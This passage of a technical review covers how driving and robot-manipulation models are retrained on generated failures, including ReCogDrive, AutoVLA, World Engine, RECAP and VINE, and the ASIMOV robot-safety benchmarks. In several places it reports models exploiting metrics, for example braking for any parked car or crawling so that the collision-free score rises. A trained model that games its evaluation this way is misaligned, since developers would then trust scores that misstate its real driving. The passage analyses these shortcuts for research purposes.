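ReCogDrive made about three-quarters of its total gain in the first round, and AutoVLA made about four-fifths of its gain in the first two. AutoVLA's error on ordinary driving fell by 13.2 per cent over the five rounds, while ReCogDrive's rose by 3.1 per cent.

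Both VLA models improved mainly by slowing down before the parked vehicle. The share of AutoVLA's plans with enough early slowing rose from 0.100 to 0.575, and ReCogDrive's from 0.297 to 0.631. The response to the pedestrian changed much less. Luo and colleagues counted a response if the planned path was more than a metre shorter with the pedestrian than in the control scene. The response rate rose from 0.090 to 0.115 for AutoVLA and from 0.045 to 0.185 for ReCogDrive. The comparison uses only the first image that shows the pedestrian, so it misses responses that begin a moment later. Even so, a developer who saw only the collision-free rate would probably assume that the models had learned to brake for pedestrians.

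LAW originally had a collision-free rate of 0.967, but its plans barely moved the car. In the control scenes, it covered 11.3 per cent of the distance that the expert drove, and every plan counted as unnecessary braking. Five rounds of training raised its progress to 87.2 per cent, which made it much more useful even though its collision-free rate fell to 0.791.

### What the control scenes prevent

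Luo and colleagues also trained ReCogDrive without the paired controls. Its collision-free rate reached 0.944, compared with 0.751 for the full method at the same stage. But its progress in the control scenes fell from 0.669 to 0.224 because it had learned to brake for the parked vehicle.

Without controls, a pedestrian steps out on every approach to an added vehicle, so the network can easily reduce its training loss by planning to stop near such vehicles. The parked cars in the ordinary recordings were not enough to prevent this. Each pedestrian scene and its control form a counterfactual pair like the tray and sink instructions, except that the images differ instead of the words. Once the pedestrian has appeared, the network has to use that part of the image to predict whether the expert brakes.

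The two views are identical until the pedestrian appears, so no network can predict which continuation will follow. The best a network can do is slow somewhat in both cases, as the expert does.

The team's limit on unnecessary braking might not have caught the problem. The limit was a rate of 0.10, and the model trained without controls had a rate of 0.050 on the test set. The braking measure compares only the first half-second of a plan with the expert's speed, so a plan that starts normally and then crawls can pass. The crawling showed up in the progress figure because that figure covers the whole plan.

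Two other shortcuts raised the main score, the collision-free rate. Dropping the image checks that removed scenes where the pedestrian appeared at the wrong time or was too small to recognise raised it to 0.804, but the braking response fell from 0.165 to 0.095. Training without any ordinary driving raised it to 0.796, but increased the error on ordinary driving by 41.3 per cent. When ordinary driving made up half of the training mix, that error increased by only 4.3 per cent, and raising the share to 80 per cent did not make the increase any smaller.

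### How much the updated quotas added

Luo and colleagues tested whether the failure map helps by training copies of ReCogDrive that shared the first round and then received scenes chosen by different rules. After 100,000 training steps, the collision-free rate was 0.751 with quotas updated every round, 0.723 with quotas from a map frozen after the first round, and 0.691 with either equal quotas or random sampling.

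Repeating the rounds without feedback made little difference. Equal quotas gave 0.695 when the model trained on all the scenes in a single stage. The benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the scenes rather than from dividing the training into rounds.

The evidence for updating the map is weaker than the evidence for having one. Updated and frozen quotas gave almost the same score at 60,000 and 80,000 steps, and the updated version's 2.8-point advantage appeared only at the last measurement. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its score runs from 0.715 to 0.787, which includes the frozen version's score of 0.723. That interval reflects only the choice of 20 test streets, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

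Some of the gain may also come from extra caution. Luo and colleagues found no consistent order in the measures other than the main score, but the two versions with feedback scored lowest on progress in the control scenes, at 0.669 and 0.665. The four without it ranged from 0.694 to 0.764.

### When better plans made the driving worse

The team then had the models drive in 163 pairs of test scenes. The simulator released the pedestrian when the car reached a certain position rather than at a fixed time, so a slow car could not arrive after the pedestrian had crossed. A safe passage means the car got past the crossing point without colliding, leaving its route or failing in another way that ended the run.

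| Model and result | Original | After open-loop training | After closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, pedestrian collisions | 0.356 | 0.749 | 0.123 |
| AutoVLA, safe passages | 0.595 | 0.227 | 0.785 |
| ReCogDrive, pedestrian collisions | 0.436 | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| ReCogDrive, safe passages | 0.153 | 0.429 | 0.859 |
| LAW, pedestrian collisions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| LAW, safe passages | 0.000 | 0.227 | 0.423 |

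Five rounds of training more than doubled AutoVLA's collision-free rate in the open-loop test, but also more than doubled its collisions when it drove. A team that relied on the open-loop score would have replaced a model that drove poorly with one that drove much worse.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that traced such gaps to three causes: errors that accumulate, other road users who do not react to the car, and situations unlike the training data. The pedestrians in both of Luo and colleagues' tests follow a script, so a lack of reactions cannot explain AutoVLA's result, but accumulating errors and unfamiliar positions remain possible causes. The tests also differ in how much of the plan matters. A five-second plan can pass the open-loop test by ending safely before the pedestrian, even if it hardly slows in the first half-second.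 In the closed-loop test, the car drives only that half-second before the model plans again.

According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop scores that account for safety can track closed-loop results better than the distance from a recorded path does, but the two kinds of test still rank some models differently. The collision-free rate accounts for safety, but it still did not correctly predict AutoVLA's closed-loop performance.

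Closed-loop training reduced AutoVLA's collisions to 0.123. The training follows the DAgger procedure. The rule-based program acts as the expert and supplies the correct path from the positions the model reaches near the crossing. Two rounds of this training increased safe passages for all three models. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive did much better than their original versions, and their progress in the control scenes was above 90 per cent of the expert's.

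LAW still passed safely in only 42.3 per cent of scenes, although it hit a pedestrian in 1.8 per cent. In most of the remaining scenes, it probably stopped and failed to start again. After the open-loop rounds, the car resumed driving once the pedestrian had gone in only 22 per cent of LAW's plans.

### A van, a parked car and a dummy on a rope

Luo and colleagues ran three versions of ReCogDrive on a full-size electric van without training any of them on real footage from the van. In an empty parking lot, a rope pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle. A trial counted as a safe passage if the safety driver did not have to brake.

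The original model passed safely in 1 of 5 trials, the version after open-loop training in 4, and the version after closed-loop training in 2. Five trials per version are too few to rank the versions reliably, but the speeds support the main result. When the dummy appeared, the open-loop version was travelling at a median of 2.87 metres per second and had 3.6 seconds before the crossing point, while the original was travelling at 3.98 metres per second and had 1.9 seconds. No version brought the van to a complete stop.

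The closed-loop version had driven best in simulation, so its result on the van is a reason not to rely on a single simulator. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training improved the first half-second of each plan but made the rest worse. In the simulated open-loop test, which covers whole plans, the model's score fell from 0.765 before closed-loop training to 0.534 after it. The delay on the van makes this explanation more plausible, because the model needed about 0.8 seconds to compute a plan there and the van would have had to keep following the old plan beyond its first half-second.

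One measurement does not fit the account of early slowing. In the control trials, where the vehicle was parked in the same way but no dummy came out, the open-loop version's median lowest speed was 3.91 metres per second. In the trials with the dummy, its speed had already fallen to 2.87 when the dummy first became visible. If the van slowed only because of the parked vehicle, it should have slowed about as much in both. The paper does not explain the difference, which could be variation between trials, or the camera may have picked up another cue, such as the rope or the person pulling it.

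The other two models planned paths for camera images recorded on the van, without driving it. AutoVLA's collision-free rate rose from 0.559 to 0.740 after open-loop training, but its progress in the control runs fell from 0.969 to 0.629. LAW still braked unnecessarily in every control check, even though training had almost eliminated this on rendered images.

### Adding a stop sign to a model that already avoids pedestrians

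For the second manoeuvre, the team used intersections where only one of the two roads has stop signs. On that road, the car must stop before the line, let any crossing vehicles pass, and then continue. In the control scenes, the signs face the other road, and the car should drive through. The failure map has bins for the arrival time of the first crossing vehicle and for scenes without one.

Luo and colleagues trained for four rounds, starting once from the original model and once from the version that had already learned the pedestrian task. The stop rate in the table is the share of plans that stop within five metres before the line.

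| Model and starting point | Stop rate before | Stop rate after | Pedestrian score before | Pedestrian score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, original | 0.100 | 0.897 | – | – |
| AutoVLA, pedestrian-trained | 0.215 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.569 |
| ReCogDrive, original | 0.000 | 0.667 | – | – |
| ReCogDrive, pedestrian-trained | 0.003 | 0.358 | 0.765 | 0.733 |

Both pedestrian-trained models kept most of the first skill but learned the second much more slowly than the original models did. The paper does not isolate the reason. Half of the generated samples in this stage came from the pedestrian task, which protects the old skill but leaves less training on stop signs. It is unclear whether the runs from the original models used the same mix. If they did not, the difference in the amount of stop-sign training could by itself account for much of the gap. Otherwise, the pedestrian training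 itself must have made the new task harder to learn.

The stop rates are also uncertain because the sealed test has only ten separate approaches to a stop line, from two intersections. In the run that started from the original ReCogDrive, the rate fell from 0.659 in the second round to 0.457 in the third, then went back up to 0.667 in the fourth.

The manoeuvre also requires waiting for crossing traffic. AutoVLA learned to do this, and the share of its plans that gave way rose from 0.461 in the original model to 0.984. ReCogDrive's share stayed at about 0.59 however often it stopped. ReCogDrive receives a single forward camera image, while AutoVLA has three cameras that also cover the front left and front right. More training scenes would not help ReCogDrive much if the crossing cars are outside its camera's view.

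### World Engine and failures from real driving logs

In *World Engine* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues use recordings to find failures instead of specifying them in advance. They start with a driving model trained by imitation. For each recorded scene, the model plans a path, and a simple simulator moves the car along it among the recorded traffic. The scene counts as a failure if the car hits something or leaves the road. The search found 5,340 failures among about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, another public driving dataset.

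*World Engine* also rebuilds the failed scenes with Gaussian splatting. A diffusion model then generates new movements for the surrounding traffic, so one recorded near-miss can become hundreds of variations, some with a car that cuts in more sharply. Because there is no expert to copy, the driving model learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for safety, progress and comfort. The training limits forgetting by penalising departures from the original model's behaviour and including recorded driving.

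The comparison of training data uses 288 rare four-second scenes. The vehicle succeeds if it neither collides nor leaves the road, and the driving score combines safety with progress.

| Training after imitation | Success rate (%) | Progress | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66 | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Common recordings | 69.63 | 51.02 | 60.21 |
| Rare recordings | 73.35 | 51.86 | 62.78 |
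| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.20 | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Driving in rare scenes | 77.96 | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Driving in rare scenes with varied traffic | 88.89 | 47.66 | 70.12 |

Training on the rare recordings raised the open-loop score in rare scenes from 47.14 to 59.20, but the closed-loop success rate did not improve until the training included simulated scenes. Synthetic replays produced almost the highest success rate but by far the lowest progress. The success rate counts only collisions and road departures, so a model can score well by driving slowly, as with LAW.

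Li and colleagues compare the full method's gain with that from about 14 times more imitation data. That figure is an extrapolation, because their largest model trained on 103,000 scenes, roughly twice as many as were used for the model they improved, and nobody knows whether the same curve continues to 700,000. The improved model did better than one trained on twice as many recordings, which is a more modest result but a solid one because the two were compared directly.

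They also applied the method to Huawei's driving system, whose base model had trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. The headline 45.5 per cent reduction in simulated collisions applies to rare scenes in which another car cuts in. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare scenes fell by 15.8 per cent, and collisions with moving objects in ordinary scenes fell by 13.2 per cent. On about 200 kilometres of roads in Shanghai, the improved model needed no intervention and the base model needed one, which is too few to estimate an intervention rate for either model.

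*World Engine* can find failures that nobody thought to list, but only if a car has recorded something similar. Luo and colleagues can build an event that no car has recorded, but someone has to think of it, write the expert's rules for it and define good behaviour. For the cup robot, a search through old recordings would find the low table only if the robot had already worked at one.

The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that developers still mostly use feedback as a fixed dataset for a single stage of training. The two studies also differ in how well repeated rounds worked. Li and colleagues report results for one round, and when they tried several on their nuPlan model, the driving became unstable. They suspect that the model, with 58.3 million parameters, was too small to absorb repeated corrections. Luo and colleagues completed five rounds with larger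 models, but they also used imitation instead of reinforcement learning and rejected any version that did worse on the development scenes, so model size may not explain why their training stayed stable.

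## Training on failed attempts and recoveries

Luo and colleagues could write driving rules for their models to copy, but nobody has such rules for folding a shirt or frothing milk. A developer whose robot fails at these tasks usually has only human demonstrations and a growing number of failed attempts to train on.

Behaviour cloning trains a robot to copy the actions in its data, so a recording of a failed grasp in which the gripper closes near a cup's rim would teach the robot to close there. Developers therefore usually leave failed attempts out, as in self-imitation, or use them only to improve a world model, as in VLAW.

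Suppose the cup robot reaches correctly for four seconds, closes its gripper near the rim, and carries the cup at a slant for another four seconds before dropping it. The recording shows an action to avoid and when the attempt went wrong. It also shows a state missing from the demonstrations, a slanted cup, from which the robot should have recovered. But the whole recording has only the label "failed", even though most of the movements were fine.

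### Scoring each action against expectation

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA from Physical Intelligence on its own attempts, including failed ones. Its method, RECAP, also uses demonstrations and attempts in which a person took over to correct the robot. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.

A separate network called the value function learns from these labels to predict how an attempt will go, given the current images and instruction. Each step subtracts 1 point, success subtracts nothing further, and failure brings a large penalty. The value V(o) is the expected total from observation o onwards. If success were certain, V(o) would be minus the number of steps left.

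The advantage of an action compares what happened next with that prediction:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(o after N steps) − V(o now)

The paper's earlier version, *π*0.6* (2025), gives N as 50 for post-training, which is about one second at the robot's 50 commands per second.

Suppose a failed attempt with the cup scores −2,000 points in total. Just before the grip, the robot succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts and needs 400 more steps when it does. The value at that point is 0.9 × (−400) + 0.1 × (−2,000) = −560. The table gives the advantage for three continuations.

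| Next 50 steps | Chance of success afterwards | Steps left if it succeeds | New value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grips the middle of the cup | 95% | 340 | −423 | −50 − 423 + 560 = +87 |
| Hovers above the cup | 90% | 400 | −560 | −50 − 560 + 560 = −50 |
| Grips near the rim | 50% | 400 | −1,200 | −50 − 1,200 + 560 = −690 |

The rim grip gets a very low score three or four seconds before the cup falls. Hovering loses points because it wastes time. The reach before the grip went as expected, so its advantage is about zero even though the attempt later failed.

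### Turning the scores into a better policy

RECAP labels each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise. The policy receives this label as short text before it generates the action, and it trains by imitation on all the data, good and bad. When the robot is running, the label is always positive. The value function isn't needed then, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

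Suppose the recordings contain 60 rim grips and 40 middle grips. Plain cloning would reproduce that mixture. If 36 of the middle grips and 6 of the rim grips carry the positive label, a policy conditioned on that label should choose the middle grip 86 per cent of the time (36 of 42). The other 54 rim grips stay in the training set, but the policy learns to associate them with the negative label.

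Like self-imitation, RECAP cannot favour the right action if the data contain no example of it. Human corrections can supply such examples. An operator watches some of the attempts and takes over when one goes wrong, and RECAP marks every action in the correction as positive, regardless of what the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators do not always act well and that taking over disrupts the movement. They see corrections as useful for fixing large mistakes and the robot's own attempts as useful for refining the details of its behaviour.

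The threshold controls how selective the policy becomes. After each round of collection, the researchers usually set it so that about 40 per cent of the robot's attempt data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations produced reliable but slow policies, they lowered the share to about 10 per cent to favour the fastest movements. In each round, they retrained the policy and the value function from their pretrained versions, because continuing from the previous round risked gradual drift.

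### Results on laundry, espresso and boxes

A two-armed robot performed the tasks, and people judged each result. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, so it rises with both speed and reliability. The table compares the final policies with versions that had the same pretraining but were then trained only on demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Time limit | Throughput | Success |
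|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | up 50% over two rounds | already near the maximum; above 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 s | more than doubled | failures roughly halved; below 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 s | more than doubled | failures roughly halved; above 90% |
| Assembling a cardboard box | 600 s | fell in round 1, then doubled in round 2 | about 90% for folding and labelling |

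The T-shirt policy trained on 300 attempts per round and improved without human corrections. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections per round. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Amin and colleagues tested each policy in the setting where it had collected its data. The results are therefore little evidence of how the policies would perform elsewhere, though the team also reports that the robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Each task also has its own copy of the model, and the reported tests don't show whether the policy for making espresso can still fold a shirt.

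One experiment targeted a known failure. The researchers laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but training and testing used the same shirt and starting position.

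### Whether the failures themselves helped

Filtered behaviour cloning is simpler and could give a developer some of these gains. It accounted for most of the improvement in the VLAW experiments, but Amin and colleagues do not include it in their comparisons.

One RECAP experiment removed all the unaided attempts and trained on demonstrations and corrections alone, which gave worse results on T-shirts and shorts. This removed successes as well as failures, so the drop can't be attributed to losing the failures alone. Another experiment tested advantage-weighted regression, which copies every action but gives low-advantage actions little weight, so it comes close to imitating only the good parts. It reached a reasonable success rate but had much lower throughput than RECAP. Both methods used the same robot data, some of it collected by RECAP policies, which should have helped advantage-weighted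 regression. But advantage-weighted regression started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so some of RECAP's lead may come from its pretraining.

Adding failed attempts to a policy's training data can make the policy worse. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained a π0 model on both successes and failures, with the reward as an extra input. This model did worse than one trained on successes alone. Its success rate at plugging chargers into unfamiliar sockets was 11.1 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent. Each attempt in the dataset has a single reward, given at the end, so the reward probably could not distinguish a good reach from the bad insertion that followed. RECAP scores each second separately and pretrains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Either difference could explain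 why labels helped in RECAP but hurt performance in this study.

### Blame and errors in the value function

To label the right action as a mistake, RECAP needs its value function's prediction to drop within about a second of the mistake. A slanted cup is easy to see in the images, but if the robot leaves an espresso machine's coffee holder slightly loose, they may look normal until the holder falls out a minute later. The predicted value then drops at the fall, and RECAP applies the negative label to whatever the arm was doing at the time.

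Amin and colleagues reply with recordings in which the predicted value fell at visible mistakes, such as an arm crumpling a folded shirt or tipping over a water filter. They describe the method as simple and highly reliable, but concede that other ways of estimating value could in principle work better. They also say they have not systematically tested choices such as the threshold and how corrections are labelled. The recordings show that the value function can detect a mistake, but not how often it attributes a failure to the wrong action.

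To save computation, pretraining scores each action more crudely, by comparing the value at that moment with the outcome of the whole attempt. In the cup example, a good reach in a failed attempt would score −2,000 + 560 = −1,440. *π*0.6* reports that this estimate is noisier but works well with large amounts of varied data, in which the same good reach also appears in many successful attempts.

Corrections could also make the value function underestimate how serious a mistake is. If an operator rescues a slanted cup that the robot alone would have dropped, the attempt may still end in success. Training on such attempts may teach the value function that a slanted cup is a minor problem. Amin and colleagues do not report a test for this. The robot's unaided attempts should limit the effect because they show what happens to the cup when nobody steps in.

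### VINE: failures for the planner only

VINE, Park and colleagues' method, makes it easier to identify what caused a failure by judging plans instead of movements. Its planner breaks a task into subgoals, such as pushing a clock aside and then putting a sponge in the cabinet. For each possible subgoal, it predicts the resulting scene as a short text description and estimates the chance of eventual success from there. It searches several sequences of subgoals and picks the best. A controller based on π0 then carries out the chosen subgoals.

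Only the planner learns from failures. The target for its estimate is 1 when an attempt has succeeded, 0 when it has failed, and otherwise its estimate for the next scene, slightly discounted. The controller trains only on successes, so it can't learn clumsy movements from failed attempts.

One simulated task was plugging in chargers, where inserting them in some orders blocks the remaining sockets. The other was packing an object into a partly filled drawer. Nearly half of the 450 plug demonstrations were failures. The table gives success rates in per cent for arrangements like those in training and for new ones.

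| Method | Plugs, familiar | Plugs, new | Drawer, familiar | Drawer, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, successes only | 68.9 | 26.7 | 73.5 | 57.5 |
| π0, with failures and rewards | 48.9 | 11.1 | 55.0 | 42.5 |
| VINE without failures | 71.1 | 28.9 | 73.2 | 52.5 |
| VINE with failures | 80.0 | 42.2 | 80.0 | 67.5 |

The last two rows are the closest comparison of training with and without failures in these studies. The version without failures has the same planner and controller but ranks plans by the model's confidence in its own text. A value estimate trained only on successes would be of little use because every example would have a good outcome. The plug results are all multiples of 1/45, so each probably comes from 45 rollouts. If so, the gain on new arrangements is only six successes. The improvement is more convincing because it appears in all four columns.

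On a real arm, VINE succeeded in 55 to 75 per cent of attempts at putting away a sponge or a towel, compared with 30 to 60 per cent for π0. Park and colleagues describe the training data for these tasks as 100 expert demonstrations and mention no failures among them, so this gain is hard to attribute to learning from failure. A further test, in simulation, did use the robot's own attempts. A trained π0 made 600 attempts, and retraining with VINE raised the average success rate over four tasks from 38.9 to 40.6 per cent, although success on one task fell from 79.1 to 70.8 per cent. These tasks offered no real choice between plans, which probably left the planner little to improve.

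VINE's value estimates are too optimistic to serve as probabilities of success. Park and colleagues' loss, as written, gives a weight of 0.7 to estimates that are too low and 0.3 to those that are too high, so it encourages overestimates, although they say it discourages them. For a plan that succeeds half the time, the estimate V that minimises the loss satisfies 0.7(1 − V) = 0.3V, so V is 0.7. The planner can still choose well, because a plan with a higher true success rate still gets a higher estimate.

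Park and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The scene descriptions leave out exact distances and contact, so the planner may reject a plan that would have worked. The planner also chooses the whole plan before the robot moves, and this choice took 24 to 33 seconds in the plug tests. An added module that switches plans when the controller becomes uncertain raised success on new drawer arrangements from 67.5 to 74.0 per cent. Because the controller was trained only on successes, it has little ability to correct itself after a disturbance. Even if the planner may recognise that pushing the cup is risky, the controller has not been trained to handle a slanted cup.

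*Failing Forward* (2026) trains one action generator on successes and another on failures, then uses both to steer the robot's actions away from those that resemble failures. Identifying which movements caused a failure matters here too, because the second generator also learns the good movements that came before each mistake.

### Generating failures with a world model

Real failures are slow to collect, and some damage the robot or its surroundings. Two teams instead generated failures with world models, but neither trained a robot policy on them.

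*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) generates failures from successful real demonstrations. Its system, Dream2Fix, alters the recorded actions around the moment when the gripper opens or closes, and the world model Ctrl-World generates a video of the altered attempt. Dream2Fix introduces four kinds of error: closing late, closing weakly, not closing, and closing in the wrong horizontal position. Because the error is introduced deliberately, the correction is known. If the hand was shifted two steps to the right, the label is to move two steps left. The cause of the failure is also known, as long as the video shows the intended failure.

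Automatic checks rejected 41.9 per cent of the videos, leaving more than 120,000. Li and colleagues used these to train a vision-language model that detects a failure, names its type and proposes a correction, which a separate program turns into robot movements. On generated videos, its correction accuracy, which includes credit for partly correct answers, was 81.3 per cent, compared with 19.7 for the best untrained alternative. On 100 real recordings it was 47.2 per cent, compared with 37.4 for Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, so the lead shrank from about 62 points to 10.

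Training on generated failures even seems to have weakened simple failure detection on the real recordings. The model correctly classified 82 per cent of them as successes or failures, down from 93 per cent before training. The drop may partly reflect the test, which Li and colleagues describe as a collection of failures. If most of the recordings were failures, a model could score well by labelling nearly everything a failure.

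When a real robot carried out the proposed corrections, it recovered from 46 per cent of the failures in these recordings, compared with 36 per cent using Gemini's. For new failures by OpenVLA, the rates were 40 and 30 per cent. Each rate comes from 50 runs, so a ten-point difference amounts to five recoveries and could be due to chance. The robot recovered from many real failures after training on generated ones alone, but the evidence that this training works better than using a good general-purpose model is weak.

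*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) takes the mistaken movement from a real failure, transfers it into a recording of a successful attempt, and uses a world model to generate what would follow in that scene. In one example, a reel of electronic parts fell outside its bin, and the motion from that attempt makes a different reel fall onto a table in the generated scene.

The same motion may succeed in a new scene, so the researchers labeled each video by what it showed and removed those with visible errors. From 108 generated videos they kept 75 failures, 69 of which showed the intended mistake. They added these to 66 real recordings to train a failure detector.

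| Training data | Failures detected | Average precision | Successful attempts with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, equal numbers of failure and normal frames | 21 of 36 | 0.31 | 4 of 41 |
| Real, five normal frames per failure frame | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and generated | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

All the test recordings were real. Adding the generated videos coincided with five more detections, but changing the mix of real frames and the amount of training had already added seven. The final run used yet another mix, so it is hard to attribute the five to the generated videos. The researchers also corrected some test labels after looking at false alarms, but scored every detector on the same final labels. Santhosh and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. In a second test with two other models and three tasks, the generated videos improved accuracy in five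 of six cases and left it unchanged in the sixth.

Neither study compares its generated failures with an equal number of additional real ones, which would be the best way to measure their value. Li and colleagues checked how closely the movement in their generated videos matched the actions they had requested. The average error in the hand's position was 0.015, compared with 0.008 for real demonstrations measured the same way. They consider this acceptable but say the physics of the generated videos needs to improve.

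The two methods also cover different failures. Dream2Fix generates only errors that current world models can reproduce reliably, and it shifts the gripper only horizontally, so it would never generate the cup robot's mistake at the low table, where the gripper closes too high. FailureGen could transfer that mistake to other cups and kitchens, but only after a real robot has made it.

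## Turning unsafe behaviour into safety constraints

A robot can succeed at its task and still hurt someone. If the cup robot carries hot coffee over a child's head and sets it on the tray, the rollout counts as a success, so training on failed attempts would not discourage the movement. The developer has to state separately what the robot must not do.

Safety of this kind requires both identifying unsafe acts and moving safely. A reasoning model identifies unsafe acts in a scene, usually in words, while the policy controls how the robot moves. The reasoning model may output a correct explanation of why hot coffee should stay away from a child while the policy swings the cup over the child. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks mostly test the ability to identify unsafe acts.

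### Scenarios from photographs and injury reports

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They use "semantic safety" to mean the common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as keeping soft toys off a hot stove or not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

The benchmark uses generated images because staging thousands of dangerous scenes was out of the question. The images started as ordinary photographs from cameras on robots and on people doing everyday tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, proposed a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and Imagen 3 edited the picture. Gemini then wrote several contexts for the new picture, each with instructions that would lead to good, neutral or bad outcomes, and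 a rule against the bad ones. A second part of the benchmark turns hospital injury reports into short text scenarios. In one, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and is in a hurry, and the model has to judge two instructions: put up "Wet Floor" signs, or leave without them.

These cases are accidents that happened to people or scenes that a model generated, not failures by the robot itself. The failure a developer can repair is an answer from the model under test that people disagree with. Sermanet and colleagues measure this with an alignment rate, the agreement between the model's judgements and human ones. Their validation sets contain 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels. The training sets contain about 2.9 million instructions but no human labels, so anyone who trains on them relies on the generating model's judgement of what is safe.

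### How a rule changes after an error

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers place at the start of a model's prompt, followed by an image, a context and an instruction. The model answers whether the instruction breaks a rule. In one example, a robot chef was instructed to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini classified this as a violation, cited the rule about fire and electricity, and proposed turning off the stove first.

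Rules that a model derives from single scenes are often too blunt. Sermanet and colleagues therefore had models amend them automatically, in part by inventing counterfactual cases that test a rule's limits. Two contexts from the paper, combined with a made-up rule, show how an amendment can work:

1. A picture shows a chainsaw on a table, and the robot is a butler clearing the dining table. Picking up the chainsaw is undesirable here, so the model writes the rule "I should not pick up a chainsaw."
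2. The model keeps the picture and changes the context. The robot now works in construction and has to demolish a wooden structure, and the instruction is to pick up the chainsaw and cut a leg off the table.
3. The rule forbids this, but people would consider the instruction reasonable. The disagreement counts as an error.
4. The model rewrites the rule: "I should not pick up a dangerous tool unless my assigned work requires it and nobody is within reach."
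5. The new rule goes back through both contexts and the other test questions, since an exception that fixes one case can permit something harmful in another.

The rewritten rule no longer mentions chainsaws, which fits the paper's observation that amendments tend to make constitutions more general. Amending one generated constitution raised its alignment rate, which measures agreement with people, from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 per cent and did better than rules written by people or no rules.

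An amendment changes the prompt, not the model's weights, so it can't cause the forgetting that retraining can. A person can read it, and a hospital and a construction site can use different versions. But the model still has to apply the rules. Sermanet and colleagues found that very short constitutions depend more on the base model being well intended, while long and detailed ones are more robust if someone has tampered with the model.

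At least one robot model did receive safety training in the same period. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists constitutions, safety training and tests on ASIMOV among the safety measures for *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's first VLA of that name. The survey's entry does not identify which unsafe answers, if any, became training examples.

### ASIMOV-2.0 and the limits of a particular robot

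Whether an act is safe also depends on the robot's body. A crate that two strong arms can carry may be too heavy for one. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, added such limits in ASIMOV-2.0. They also improved the injury scenarios, using 2023 reports from a US system that collects emergency-department data from about 100 hospitals. One model writes each scenario, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. Five people then answer the safety questions, and the researchers drop scenarios where their answers differ too much.

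The benchmark has 319 text scenarios, 287 short videos generated with Veo 3, and 164 images, each paired with a physical constraint. Jindal and colleagues tested the large and small models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in September 2025. All of these models now have successors. The text results show where the larger models were weak.

| Question about a text scenario | Accuracy |
|---|---|
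| Which injury is most likely? | 92.3%, average of three large models |
| Is the risk highly severe? | 88.7%, average of the same three |
| Is a proposed action safe? | 74%, top models |
| How severe would the injury be after the action? | 66%, top models |

The models recognised dangerous situations much more reliably than they predicted how an action would change them, and a robot needs those predictions to choose its actions. Performance also dropped when the models were given a video instead of a written description, by 40 per cent for GPT-5 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1.

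The constraint test was harder still. The model reads a description of the robot, for example that each arm can lift 10 kilograms, that heavier objects need both arms, and that anything over 20 kilograms is forbidden. It must then point to the items in a picture that the robot may lift. Pointing to any forbidden object counts as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6 to 75 per cent, and the models made the most errors on questions about the shape and type of the gripper. One constraint is that a simple clamp must not lift an object that would swing round in its grip because its weight is off-centre. The cup robot's rim grip is a similar mistake.

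Jindal and colleagues built training data to address this weakness. Each example gives the robot's physical limits and written reasoning that applies them before the answer. For a 15-kilogram crate, the steps might be to estimate the weight, compare it with the 10-kilogram limit for one arm, and conclude that the robot needs both arms. They trained models on these examples with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the reasoning and the answer, and with reinforcement learning. The resulting models outperformed all the frontier models in the study on safety understanding and had the best results on constraint satisfaction.

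This is the clearest documented case in the ASIMOV work of a measured weakness leading to new training data. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning alone, because models without this training, including the small ones, also became safer when allowed to think for longer. The trained model only answers questions and points to things in pictures, so the paper's test does not show whether a robot arm it directed would leave the heavy crate alone.

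### ASIMOV-Agentic and Gemini Robotics 2

The next benchmark is more closely tied to controlling a robot. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that separates reasoning from movement. Gemini Robotics ER 2 watches the scene, plans the steps and calls a VLA to carry out each one. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes it as a high-level brain that leaves motor control to the VLA.

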